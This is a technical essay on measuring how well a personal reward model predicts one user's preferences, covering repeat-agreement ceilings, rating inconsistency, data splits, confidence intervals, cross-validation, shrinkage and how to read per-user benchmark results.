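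The small sample adds more uncertainty. With 32 agreements out of 40, the 95% interval for her true repeat agreement runs from about 65% to 90%. Because the mix of easy and hard items is also unknown, her ceiling could be from about 65% to 94%. A model that scores 70% might be close to her ceiling or far below it.

A score can also exceed the ceiling by luck. On 50 items, chance typically moves a perfect model's score by four or five points, so a score of 92% would not be suspicious if the ceiling were 88.7%. A score of 100% would suggest that the model had access to the answers, or that Ana's true agreement is higher than she measured.

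### Why a score can exceed 100% of repeat agreement

Dividing the model's accuracy by Ana's repeat agreement to adjust for her inconsistency, as studies that compare simulated people with the real ones often do, can produce a score above 100%. A perfect model could score 88.7 / 80, or 111%. This is because her repeat agreement compares two judgments that both contain errors, while a perfect model's accuracy compares one such judgment with an error-free prediction. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model knows Ana better than she knows herself.

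If all items are equally hard, the expected ratio for a perfect model peaks at about 121%, when repeat agreement is near 59%. It falls to 100% when her choices are entirely random or entirely consistent. A ratio of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a model has reached the limit.

The figures in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show how this can mislead. Its model predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, and people repeated 73.9% of theirs after three days. The ratio is 98.5%, which looks almost perfect. But the ceiling could be as high as 84.6%, which would leave the model 12 points short. The repeat figure also comes from only 46 comparisons by ten people, so its own 95% interval is roughly 60% to 84%. (Participants could also answer "about the same", so the two-option formula is only an approximation here.)

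Ana should report the accuracy, the repeat agreement and the range for the ceiling separately. For a model that scores 70%, she would write "70%, against a ceiling of 80% to 88.7%" and add the sampling intervals.

### What the reversals mean

A ceiling treats every reversal as the same kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response, and they recommend handling each one differently. They looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and classified 44 cases in which the same person had given different scores to an identical prompt and response:

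| Type of response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: something went wrong with the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
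| Genuine preference that has not fully settled | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. Genuine preferences can be used for training.

These cases don't show that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 for having scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The sample therefore leaves out every identical item that somebody rated consistently. They also report that all the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. That is partly true by definition, because they identified non-attitudes by the lack of any plausible basis for a preference.

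The broader counts cover pairs of ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%), a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The prompts were paired by a computed similarity score, so some of the differences may be reasonable. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the other three, the prompts meant the same thing, yet the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In one case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

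Ana should also look at the direction of her reversals. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so the inconsistency was not just random error around a shared average. If seven of Ana's eight reversals went from the warmer letter to the curter one, her taste may have shifted between the rounds, or she may have read more carefully in the second. The formula would then describe her judgments poorly, because it assumes independent errors around a fixed preference.

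She can judge the eight reversed items a third time, still without seeing the model's predictions, and keep the majority verdict. This takes about half an hour and, if all items are equally hard, raises the expected ceiling on the 40 repeated items from 88.7% to 96.5%. If the reversals all come from items she judges at random, a third judgment doesn't help and the ceiling stays at 80%. She should therefore be able to answer "no preference" the third time.

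Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain most inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and the type of content. Inattention could still explain some cases, and they concede that people may have confused the ends of the scale in some of the most extreme ones.

### Earlier evidence from film ratings

Researchers who build recommender systems ran into this limit decades ago. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, credit two earlier papers with showing that people rate the same item differently at different times: *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) and *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009). In 2004, Jonathan Herlocker and others named the resulting limit the "magic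 barrier". Beyond it, a system may appear to become more accurate only because it is fitting the noise in people's ratings.

For numerical ratings, the barrier is a lower limit on error rather than an upper limit on accuracy. Said and Bellogín define it as the square root of the average variance in repeated ratings. They estimated it in 2011 on the film site Moviepilot, where 306 users gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated. Their estimate may count changes in taste as noise, because some of the original ratings may have been old. It also measures the spread of only two ratings per film around their own average, which gives half the true variance on average if the errors are independent.

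They also estimated a barrier for each user and looked for a way to predict it without repeats. Their measure of "coherence" is higher when someone gives similar ratings to films that share a feature, such as genre. It correlated with the barrier, and recommendations had smaller errors for more coherent users. But someone who loves half of all comedies and hates the rest would look incoherent even if they never changed a rating. Ana could have the same problem if she likes curt reminders to clients and warm letters to friends, so repeats are a safer measure for her.

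Jasberg and Sizov collected more repeats per person. Their 67 participants rated five trailers five times each, and 213 of the 335 sets of ratings varied. They then used the ratings to compare three recommenders. One was perfect by construction because it always predicted the person's average rating, yet it did not always score best. A comparison of two good models for Ana could go wrong in the same way, since the errors in her judgments may happen to favour the worse model.

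They also took the noise they had measured and assigned it at random to 2.8 million ratings by other people from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. They concluded that the winning system could still be improved by about 20%. Applying noise measured in one group to another group's ratings gives at best a rough average for a large dataset, and it can't be used to determine how consistent any one person in the second group was.

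### Estimating reliability for each person

Average repeat agreement can hide differences between people, just as average accuracy can. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a pooled figure of 68%, from 75 comparisons by ten people. If six of them agreed with themselves 80% of the time and the other four chose at random, the average would also be 68%, but the ceiling would be at least 80% for the first six and 50% for the other four.

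*Putting the individual into reliability* (Williams, Martin and Rast, 2021) shows how much people can differ in consistency. It reanalyses data from a task in which 121 people counted the digits on a screen, where the count could match the digit shown (22) or conflict with it (222). The usual method, which assumes that everyone's reaction times are equally noisy, gave a reliability of 0.21 for the whole group, where 1 is perfect. A model that let the noise differ between people gave individual reliabilities from 0.08 to 0.51. The least consistent person's reaction times had a standard deviation of 321 milliseconds, against 94 for the most consistent.

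Reaction times may vary more than considered choices do, so we shouldn't expect the same spread in people's judgments of letters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the PluriHarms annotators' consistency, though they couldn't rule out small effects. Since we can't rely on Ana's background to predict her consistency, she still has to judge some items twice.

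Even the individual figures from Williams and colleagues partly depend on other people. They calculate each person's reliability as

variance between people / (variance between people + that person's own variance)

If researchers added unusually slow people to the sample, everyone's reliability would rise, although nobody had become more consistent. *Extending reliability to intensive longitudinal data with the Kalman filter* (Hunter, 2026) proposes a coefficient for a single person. It is the real variation in that person's scores over time divided by the total variation in those scores, and it allows each day's state to depend on the day before. Hunter notes that Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick began their classic book on test theory with repeated measurements of one person, then abandoned the approach partly because they could not easily handle this dependence.

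Hunter's coefficient needs a long series of numerical scores, so it would suit daily ratings on Ana's Personal Questionnaire better than her 40 either-or choices. Her choices can also depend on each other over time. If she did all 40 repeats in one evening while irritable, her mood could affect many of them, and the interval of 65% to 90% would be too narrow. Spreading the repeats over two weeks helps reduce this dependence.

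### Consistency with an unintended criterion

Suppose Ana chooses the shorter letter every time. She will repeat all 40 choices, her estimated ceiling will be 100%, and a reward model that only counts words will predict every choice. If she wants short letters, the model is right. But she may be choosing them because reading 50 pairs on her phone is tiring, in which case the model has learned how the test affects her choices instead of which letters she wants to send.

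Consistency checks cannot detect this kind of error or a consistent misreading of the question. To detect misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing groups of people statistically or interviewing each person about how they understood the criterion. With one person, there are no groups to compare, so someone has to ask Ana how she understood the question. Asking which letter she would send leaves less room for misreading than asking "Which is more helpful?", but it doesn't prevent errors caused by fatigue.

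Researchers can also write pairs for which the suspected criterion and the intended one favor different judgments. Qiu and colleagues did this to test whether similar formatting makes people think two responses are more alike than they are. They took three pairs of responses that differed in content and edited them to share headings, bullet points and stock phrases. All three got lower ratings for similarity of meaning than ordinary low-similarity pairs, but two got higher ratings for overall similarity and the third got the same. Three pairs are weak evidence, but they suggest that formatting influenced the overall judgment.

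For Ana, a helper could write ten pairs in which the shorter letter leaves out something the client needs, such as the amount owed or the due date. If she still picks the short letter in most of them, the helper should point out the omissions and ask whether she would send those letters. If she would, brevity matters more to her than anyone had assumed. If she wouldn't, she needs to judge her test items again, fewer at a time and on a larger screen.

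## Holding back test data when there are few judgments

Based on Ana's repeats, the highest accuracy she could expect from any model is between 80% and 88.7%. Her personal reward model agrees with her choice on 36 of her 50 test items, or 72%. How much that score means depends on whether the items were new to the model and how far luck can move a score based on only 50 items. Testing on more comparisons would reduce the effect of luck but leave fewer for training the model.

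### How few comparisons one person supplies

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* tests reward models on newcomers, people whose data was not used to build the shared model. Each newcomer supplies an average of 14.5 comparisons in PRISM, 49.2 in Pref-LaMP and 100 in TLDR, where annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. These comparisons have to cover both fitting and testing. If half of a PRISM newcomer's 14.5 comparisons are used for testing, one different answer changes that person's score by about 14 percentage points.

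Pref-LaMP pairs the title a researcher gave a paper with the title of a similar paper, and counts the researcher's own title as the preferred one. Its 49 judgments are therefore inferred, and nobody was asked to compare the titles.

Larger counts can also overstate how much independent data a person has provided. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses 137,000 comparisons from about 770 participants in Community Alignment, an average of 178 each. But a turn with four responses yields about three comparisons, so those 178 come from only about 59 turns in 23 conversations. In the paper's version of PRISM, the average person's 41 comparisons come from about six conversations.

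*Drift* (2025) concludes that PRISM has too few instances per user, at most 50, to build a reference reward model for any of them. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) set aside a fifth of each Chatbot Arena user's data for testing and looked for users with at least 25 comparisons left for fitting. They found 38, with about 15 test items each.

Cutting the test set further can distort even a pooled score. To save computation, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis* bases its main PRISM results on one test comparison from each of 139 people. The general reward model scores 77.9% on these comparisons, but 64.5% on all the newcomers' test comparisons. Chance typically moves a score based on 139 comparisons by about 4 points, so the ones used were probably easier than the rest.

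### Which comparisons to hold back

Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model during fitting, which can easily happen with PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants first rate up to four responses from different models. The conversation then continues with the highest-rated model, which offers two responses per turn. Four ratings give six comparisons. If a random split puts "A over B" and "B over C" in the fitting set and "A over C" in the test set, the test answer follows from the other two. A second-turn prompt also reveals which first-turn response won, because it includes the conversation so far.

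Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend deciding what will be new when the model is in use, then holding back whole units of that kind for testing. In their example, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent cases if the model has to work for someone new. Ana's model only has to work for Ana, so the new unit will be a conversation, a topic or a date.

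| Split | What can still leak | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Other comparisons from the same conversation | Can the model fill gaps in conversations it has partly seen? |
| By conversation | Facts and phrases from related conversations | Will it work in a new conversation on a familiar topic? |
| By topic | Habits of the period, such as Ana's mood that month | Will it work for a kind of request it has not seen? |
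| By date | Topics and conversations that continue past the cut-off | Will it work next month? |

Ana's 160 different items concern 32 client matters, with five comparisons each. She will use the assistant for new matters of familiar kinds, so a program randomly picks ten whole matters for the test and leaves 22 for fitting. If she wanted to know whether a model fitted to payment reminders also suits her letters of condolence, she would hold back every letter of condolence. The score would probably be lower, because that is a harder test.

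Her schedule rules out a split by date, since she judges the test items in the first two weeks and the fitting items throughout. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of detecting emotion from pulse sensors, does split each person's data by date, using full days so that samples taken within a minute of each other don't land on both sides. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants came back after two years to judge models trained on their old ratings. Adapting a model to each person's ratings gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's. This may be because the participants' preferences had changed or because six conversations were too few to learn from, and a split by date can't distinguish the two.

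How much a careless split inflates accuracy varies widely. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) tests models that classify recordings of brain activity. Their accuracy on six datasets ranged from 69% to 100% when samples from the same people were on both sides of the split, but fell to chance level when the people on each side were different. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for an optical method of measuring brain activity, is closer to Ana's case because it splits data within each person. Replacing shuffled trials with consecutive blocks lowered accuracy by only about one point, mostly because of four tasks. Nobody can know in advance which case applies to Ana's letters, so it is safer to hold back whole matters.

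A model can learn some shortcuts that no split in the table will reveal. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM favour responses from some of the 21 language models that wrote them. If one assistant wrote most of the letters Ana liked, her model could score well by recognizing that assistant's style, then fail when she switches to another. An early version of Pref-LaMP had a similar fault because language models had written the rejected titles, so a simple classifier could identify them without learning anyone's preferences. Ana can guard against this by having one assistant write both responses in every pair.

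The fitting set must exclude Ana's answers to the 40 repeats and any profile of her that someone wrote after reading the test letters.

### What 36 out of 50 can show

The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a score. For a score p on n items, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 36 out of 50, the confidence interval runs from 58.3% to 82.5%. Ana can conclude that the model does better than guessing, but she can't tell whether it is a mediocre model at 60% or one at 80% that may already have reached her ceiling. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many comparisons, because the width shrinks with the square root of their number. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would need about 310 test comparisons.

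The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and five comparisons about one client are not. If the model misjudges how formal Ana is with that client, it may get several of them wrong. The usual correction divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per matter and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes within a matter. With m = 5 and a correlation of 0.2, Ana's 50 items are worth only about 28 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 53% and 85%. She would learn more from the same 50 judgments if they came from 50 different matters.

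### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every item for both fitting and testing. Ana would divide her 32 matters into four groups of eight, called folds, with 40 comparisons in each. She would fit the model to three folds and test it on the fourth, repeating this until she had tested on each fold once. She would then have 160 test results instead of 50, and at 72% the interval would narrow to between about 64% and 78%.

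In her case, most of the 160 results would measure the wrong thing, because her 110 fitting comparisons are quick choices and her standard is the considered verdict. Getting considered verdicts on all of them would take another five and a half hours, which may be worth the time if she needs a more precise answer.

Cross-validation has other limits for one person:

- It tests four models, each fitted to 120 comparisons, but Ana will use a fifth one fitted to all 160. The score describes the fitting procedure and is probably a little pessimistic, since the final model has more data.
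- The four results are not independent, because any two of the models share 80 of their 120 fitting comparisons. Baygin and colleagues warn that the spread between folds is not a confidence interval. The Wilson interval for 160 items is only approximate too, and probably too narrow.
- All the data come from the same four weeks, so rearranging them can't show how the model will do in the fifth.

The folds also have to contain whole matters. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests one comparison at a time, so the other four comparisons from the same matter would stay in the fitting set. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes a better variant for one person's data, which leaves out a whole recording session at a time. For Ana, that would mean leaving out a whole matter at a time.

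### The cost of reusing the test set

Suppose the developer tries ten variants of Ana's model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and reports the one that does best on her 50 test items. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 80% and seem to have reached the lower end of Ana's ceiling.

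If the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the bonus falls to about 5 points. But developers also make many choices they don't think of as variants, such as when to stop training or how to word a prompt.

*SynthesizeMe* generates ten sets of reasoning about a person and keeps the one that best predicts some of that person's other comparisons. With very few comparisons, this choice can be close to random. If ten candidates only guess and each is tested on three comparisons, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets all three right. Ryan and colleagues avoid reporting such inflated scores by measuring accuracy on a separate set.

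Ana's developer can do the same by choosing among variants with cross-validation on the 110 fitting comparisons and scoring only the winner on the 50 test items. Her quick choices are good enough for choosing a variant, though they may favour one that is better at predicting first impressions. If the developer also needs a score for the whole selection process that isn't inflated by the selection itself, nested cross-validation repeats the choice inside each outer fold. With four outer folds, three inner ones and ten variants, it takes 4 × (3 × 10 + 1) = 124 fits. This requires little compute if each fit adjusts a few weights, but a lot if each fit trains a language model.

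If the developer changes the model after seeing the test score or reading the 14 items it got wrong, all 50 test items become development data, and the next version needs to be tested on new ones.

### Borrowing strength from other people

If the developer has tested the same kind of model on many other people, their results also say something about Ana's. Suppose the average accuracy is 65%, and people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. A score of 72% is then more likely to be a lucky result than an unlucky one, because more people lie below 72% than above it. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving Ana's score towards the average:

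estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × population mean

w = (between-person SD)² / ((between-person SD)² + (standard error)²)

The standard error of Ana's score is 6.35 points, so w = 64 / (64 + 40.3) = 0.61. The estimate is 0.61 × 72 + 0.39 × 65, or about 69%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 79%.

The 8 points must be the standard deviation of people's true accuracies. Their scores vary more, because luck adds to the differences between people. If everyone judged 50 items and the scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true accuracies would be √(10.4² − 6.6²), or about 8 points.

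The formula pulls estimates for unusual people towards the average, although a personal model is meant to serve people who differ from it. If Ana's model is truly right 85% of the time and scores exactly that, the formula reports about 79%. The formula also assumes that Ana is like a random draw from the comparison group. A figure from strangers discussing politics with chatbots may be a poor guide to how well a model ranks her business letters.

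Using other people's data to fit the model carries a similar risk. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a method that learns from all users together beat training a separate model for each user by up to 6%. But one of their eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model worked well for this user, while the shared method only partly captured the user's preferences and the general model failed.

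Defenders of shrinkage can reply that Ana's raw score is also wrong, by an unknown amount. Shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average, though worse for some people far from the mean. The pull toward the mean also weakens as her own data grow. With 200 test items, her score would get 86% of the weight. The developer can also use a comparison group more like her, or a distribution that allows for more extreme people and so pulls them in less.

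These replies justify shrinkage for a developer deciding which of a thousand users should get a personal model. They are weaker for Ana, who cares about the error in one estimate rather than the average error over a thousand. She should report 72% and its Wilson interval as her result, and give the 69% separately, along with the group used to calculate it.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

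Some comparisons provide more information than others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information in a choice is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model gives to one of the responses. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.05 when P is 95%, so a comparison at 50% provides about five times as much information as one at 95%. Good methods can work well with few answers. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a method called UserAlign, which used up to 10 comparisons per person to choose among 20 responses, or up to 20 comparisons to choose among 40 images. It outperformed simpler methods both in simulations and with human participants.

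The developer could pick about half of the pairs in Ana's fitting set this way and draw the rest at random. Ana may have no preference on some of the pairs that are hard for the model to predict, and her answers to those would not improve its predictions.

The test set should be a random sample of the comparisons she will face. If it isn't, each result needs a weight equal to one divided by the item's probability of selection. Suppose the assistant has produced 500 pairs, of which the model finds 100 difficult and 400 easy, and Ana judges 25 of each:

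| Pairs | In the pool | Judged | Model correct | Weight per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 100 | 25 | 14 (56%) | 4 |
| Easy | 400 | 25 | 22 (88%) | 16 |

The raw score is again 36 out of 50, or 72%. The weighted score is (14 × 4 + 22 × 16) / 500, or 81.6%, which estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool. Oversampling difficult pairs shows how the model handles them, but it doesn't make this estimate more precise than a random sample would.

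Reweighting can't recover the accuracy on everything a person rated if some pairs had no chance of being selected for the test. Two tests built from PRISM have this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) pairs the highest- and lowest-rated responses in each interaction, so its test rarely includes close choices between two good responses. Ryan and colleagues did the opposite, keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed.

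### Dividing 50, 200 or 500 judgments

The number of comparisons to use for fitting depends on how much the model has already learned from other people's data. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one comparison per person to 72.7% with three, then stayed level with four. For *SynthesizeMe*, each additional comparison between 2 and 15 added about 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues gained only half a point by going from 10 to 50 comparisons per new simulated user. A model that has learned less from other people needs more data for fitting. If Ana's model builds on a good shared one, her later comparisons may be more useful in the test set.

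Researchers differ on the proportions. Cai and colleagues divide each person's data equally between fitting and testing, while Xu and colleagues use 80% and 20%. Neither division sets anything aside for repeats. These are reasonable starting points for her:

| Total | Fitting | Testing | Repeats | Time | Interval for a score of about 72% | Interval for repeat agreement of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
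| 50 | 40, by cross-validation | The same 40 | 10 | 3 h 20 min | 57% to 84% | 49% to 94% |
| 200 | 110 | 50 | 40 | 7 h 50 min | 58% to 82.5% | 65% to 90% |
| 500 | 260 | 160 | 80 | 20 h 20 min | 64% to 78% | 70% to 87% |

The times are based on one minute for a quick choice and four for a considered one. The intervals are calculated for independent items, so each comparison should concern a different matter where possible.

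With 50 judgments, a separate test set would be too small to be useful, so Ana considers every choice carefully and cross-validates. The interval for her score is then almost as narrow as with 200 judgments. But it applies to models fitted to only 30 comparisons each, and the developer must choose one variant beforehand because no data are left to compare variants. Ten repeated comparisons can reveal that she is answering almost at random, but they can't provide a usable ceiling for her score.

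With 200, she can keep the test set separate and let the developer choose among variants using the fitting data.

With 500 comparisons at seven a day, she would be judging for about ten weeks. She could save 50 of the 160 test items for the final two weeks and fit the model only to earlier comparisons, which gives her a small test of how well it predicts her later judgments. If nobody looks at those results until the model is final, they also provide a score on items the developer hasn't used to improve the model, unlike the other 110.

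## Reading benchmark scores averaged over many people

Ana's model scored 72% on 50 test items, which are too few for her to tell whether the score is mediocre or close to her ceiling. Published benchmarks could help her judge whether the score is plausible and whether another method might do better. But most benchmarks report an average over many people, and the method with the best average can be the worse choice for most users.

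Suppose researchers test two methods on ten users and know each user's true accuracy:

| | Seven of the users | The other three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 67% | 85% | 72.4% |
| Method B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Method A's average benchmark score is 2.4 points higher than Method B's, but seven of the ten users would be better off with B. If Ana knows only the averages, she will pick A. If she resembles a random user from this group, there is a 70% chance that B would be better for her.

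An average can also describe almost nobody. In 1906, visitors to an English livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton found that their average guess, 1,197 pounds, was exactly right. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) point out in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* that only one visitor guessed that weight. The guesses ran from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400.

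### When a group result applies to each member

A group result safely describes each member if the group is ergodic, meaning that its members are interchangeable and do not change over time. Observing one member for a long time would then give the same result as observing every member once.

If users choose the shorter of two responses 70% of the time, each user might do so in 70% of cases, or 70% of users might always choose the shorter one and the rest never. The pooled figure is the same either way, but it predicts what any one user will do only in the first case.

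A relationship found across people can even reverse within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Preference data could hide a similar reversal. People who ask difficult questions may choose longer responses than people who ask easy ones, although each of them prefers the shorter of two responses to the same question. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, studied over 4,000 children and adolescents doing a task in which they sometimes had to stop themselves from responding. They found that links between brain activity and behaviour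 across people often ran in the opposite direction to the links within each person from trial to trial.

Fisher and colleagues compared correlations across people at one moment with correlations within each person over time, using six datasets that recorded people's moods or heart activity many times. The two approaches gave statistically equivalent means for 14 of 15 variables, but the average correlations matched in only four of nine comparisons. In all nine, the within-person correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as the across-people correlations did from one moment to the next.

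The average correlation between fear and avoidance was 0.46 across people but 0.23 within them. Lundh (2023) notes in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* that a few people had a negative correlation, so they seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

Some of this variation must be chance, because a correlation calculated from one person's answers is only an estimate. After Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of each answer on the next, the individual correlations between fear and avoidance had a standard deviation of 0.21. With about 130 answers per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.085. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of √(0.21² − 0.085²), or about 0.19, so most of the variation comes from real differences between people.

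Adolf and Fried object in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that a group result can apply to individuals even when the strict conditions fail. For example, if method A beat method B by one point for some users and by ten for others, the users would not be interchangeable, but A would still be the right choice for all of them. Ana can therefore use a benchmark whose users differ, as long as it shows how many of them its conclusion holds for.

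### Counting the people who benefit

Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, call this number the pervasiveness of an effect. They illustrate it with four invented datasets in which 50 people take a test twice. The average gain is 57.36 points and highly significant in every dataset. All 50 people improve in the first dataset, but six get worse in the last.

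McManus and colleagues did the same count with real data. They reanalysed ten published papers on moral and social judgment whose claims rested on group averages, and found that the claims fitted between 3% and 50% of participants. One claim, from an earlier experiment of their own, was that people think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a relative, but worse of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative. Only 62 of 203 participants showed the whole pattern. The researchers went looking for such cases, so their figures don't show how common the problem is, and a claim that combines several comparisons will naturally fit fewer people. Still, about three quarters of the 244 researchers they surveyed took claims based on group averages to be about most of the participants.

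A raw count of the users for whom one method scores higher can mislead too, because it treats differences due to chance as real. Suppose method A is 3 percentage points more accurate than B for every user, the two disagree on 20% of comparisons, and each user supplies 15 test comparisons. A would score higher for about 49% of users, tie for 23% and score lower for 29%. Someone who only counted would wrongly conclude that A fails to help half the users.

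Subtracting variances gives a better answer. Suppose A leads by 3 points on average, and its lead has a standard deviation of 12.5 points across users. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, so the true leads have a standard deviation of √(12.5² − 11.5²), or 4.9 points. If they follow a bell curve, A is really better for about 73% of users. Small errors in either variance can change this estimate a lot, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Ana can only calculate it if the benchmark publishes results for each user.

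### Do Chatbot Arena's users really disagree?

Chatbot Arena combines its users' votes into one global ranking of AI models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) asked how well that ranking represents individual users. Of the 13,383 users in a public dataset, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users cast an average of 59 votes each, on 20 models.

The researchers ranked the models separately for each user, using two methods. The Bradley-Terry formula here scores each AI model instead of each response. Elo, a rating system from chess, starts all models at the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote. The researchers then correlated each user's ranking with the global one, using only the models that the user had judged. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

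The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the aggregate, and that a single leaderboard is misleading for choosing a model. They consider the Bradley-Terry result more revealing and think Elo may understate the disagreement.

However, each user's ranking rests on very few votes. A vote involves two models, so 59 votes spread over 20 models give each model about six appearances. A model that deserves to win half the time will win at most two out of six in about a third of cases. Even users who shared the global ranking exactly would therefore produce personal rankings that differed from it. The correlation to expect from them is roughly

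√(s² / (s² + 0.25/n))

where n is the number of appearances per model and s is the standard deviation of the models' true win rates. The paper doesn't give s, so we have to assume a value. With 0.15, about two thirds of the models would win between 35% and 65% of their votes.

| Assumed standard deviation of true win rates | Expected correlation with 25 votes | Expected correlation with 59 votes |
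|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

These are the correlations for users who don't disagree with the global ranking. The observed Elo figure of 0.43 is at the bottom of the range in the middle row. Since a few heavy voters raise the average (one had 380 queries), the typical user cast fewer than 59 votes and belongs between the two columns. Dividing 0.43 by the expected values suggests that users' true rankings correlate with the global one at between 0.73 and 1 on average. So the Elo result is compatible with anything from almost no disagreement to moderate disagreement.

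The Bradley-Terry figure of 0.04 is harder to explain. It is too low to come from sparse votes alone, at least on these assumptions. But it can't simply reflect people's preferences either, because if users' choices had nothing to do with the global ranking, Elo shouldn't produce a correlation of 0.43 from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the aggregate. Yet a user's Elo ratings start out equal and depend only on that user's votes, so smoothing would pull the models towards a tie, not the global order.

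The problem may be the individual Bradley-Terry scores. A model that wins every vote has no finite score, because raising its score always improves the fit, so the result depends on when the software stops fitting. With three appearances, an average model wins all or loses all of them a quarter of the time. This would make the rankings unstable, but it's not clear that it would remove nearly all agreement with the global ranking, so someone would have to check the calculation.

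The most negative correlations could be due to chance. Gârbacea and colleagues say that the leaderboard misleads users with negative correlations, the lowest of which was −0.55 by Bradley-Terry. But if 115 people ranked 20 models at random, the lowest correlation would typically be between −0.5 and −0.6. The paper's confidence intervals don't rule this out, because the researchers calculated them by resampling users. The interval for the Elo average, 0.39 to 0.48, shows that other active users would probably give a similar average, but not whether any one user's ranking would stay the same with new votes.

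A split-half check, which the paper does not report, would address this. The researchers would divide each user's votes at random into two halves, rank the models from each half, and correlate the two rankings. They would also correlate halves from different users. With 59 votes and the same assumption about win rates, two halves from one user should correlate at about 0.21. Halves from different users should also correlate at about 0.21 if everyone shares one ranking, but at about zero if users' rankings are unrelated. The gap between the two correlations would measure how much people differ, and 115 users would be enough to easily detect the gap of 0.21 expected if their rankings are unrelated.

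Gârbacea and colleagues also ran an analysis that could have separated real differences from noise. They trained a model to predict users' ratings from the topics and style of their queries. Luck in the votes can't be predicted from someone's writing style, so success on new users would be good evidence of real differences. The model's prediction error was lower than that of a simple average, by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But they chose the model's design by its error on the same 18 users they tested it on, so the improvement is probably overstated.

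Even a convincing result would not explain why users differ. One person may rank a model highly because they ask it for code, and another may rank it low because they ask for stories, even if both would choose the same responses to the same prompts. The difference in their rankings is still useful for choosing an assistant, but it doesn't show that their tastes differ.

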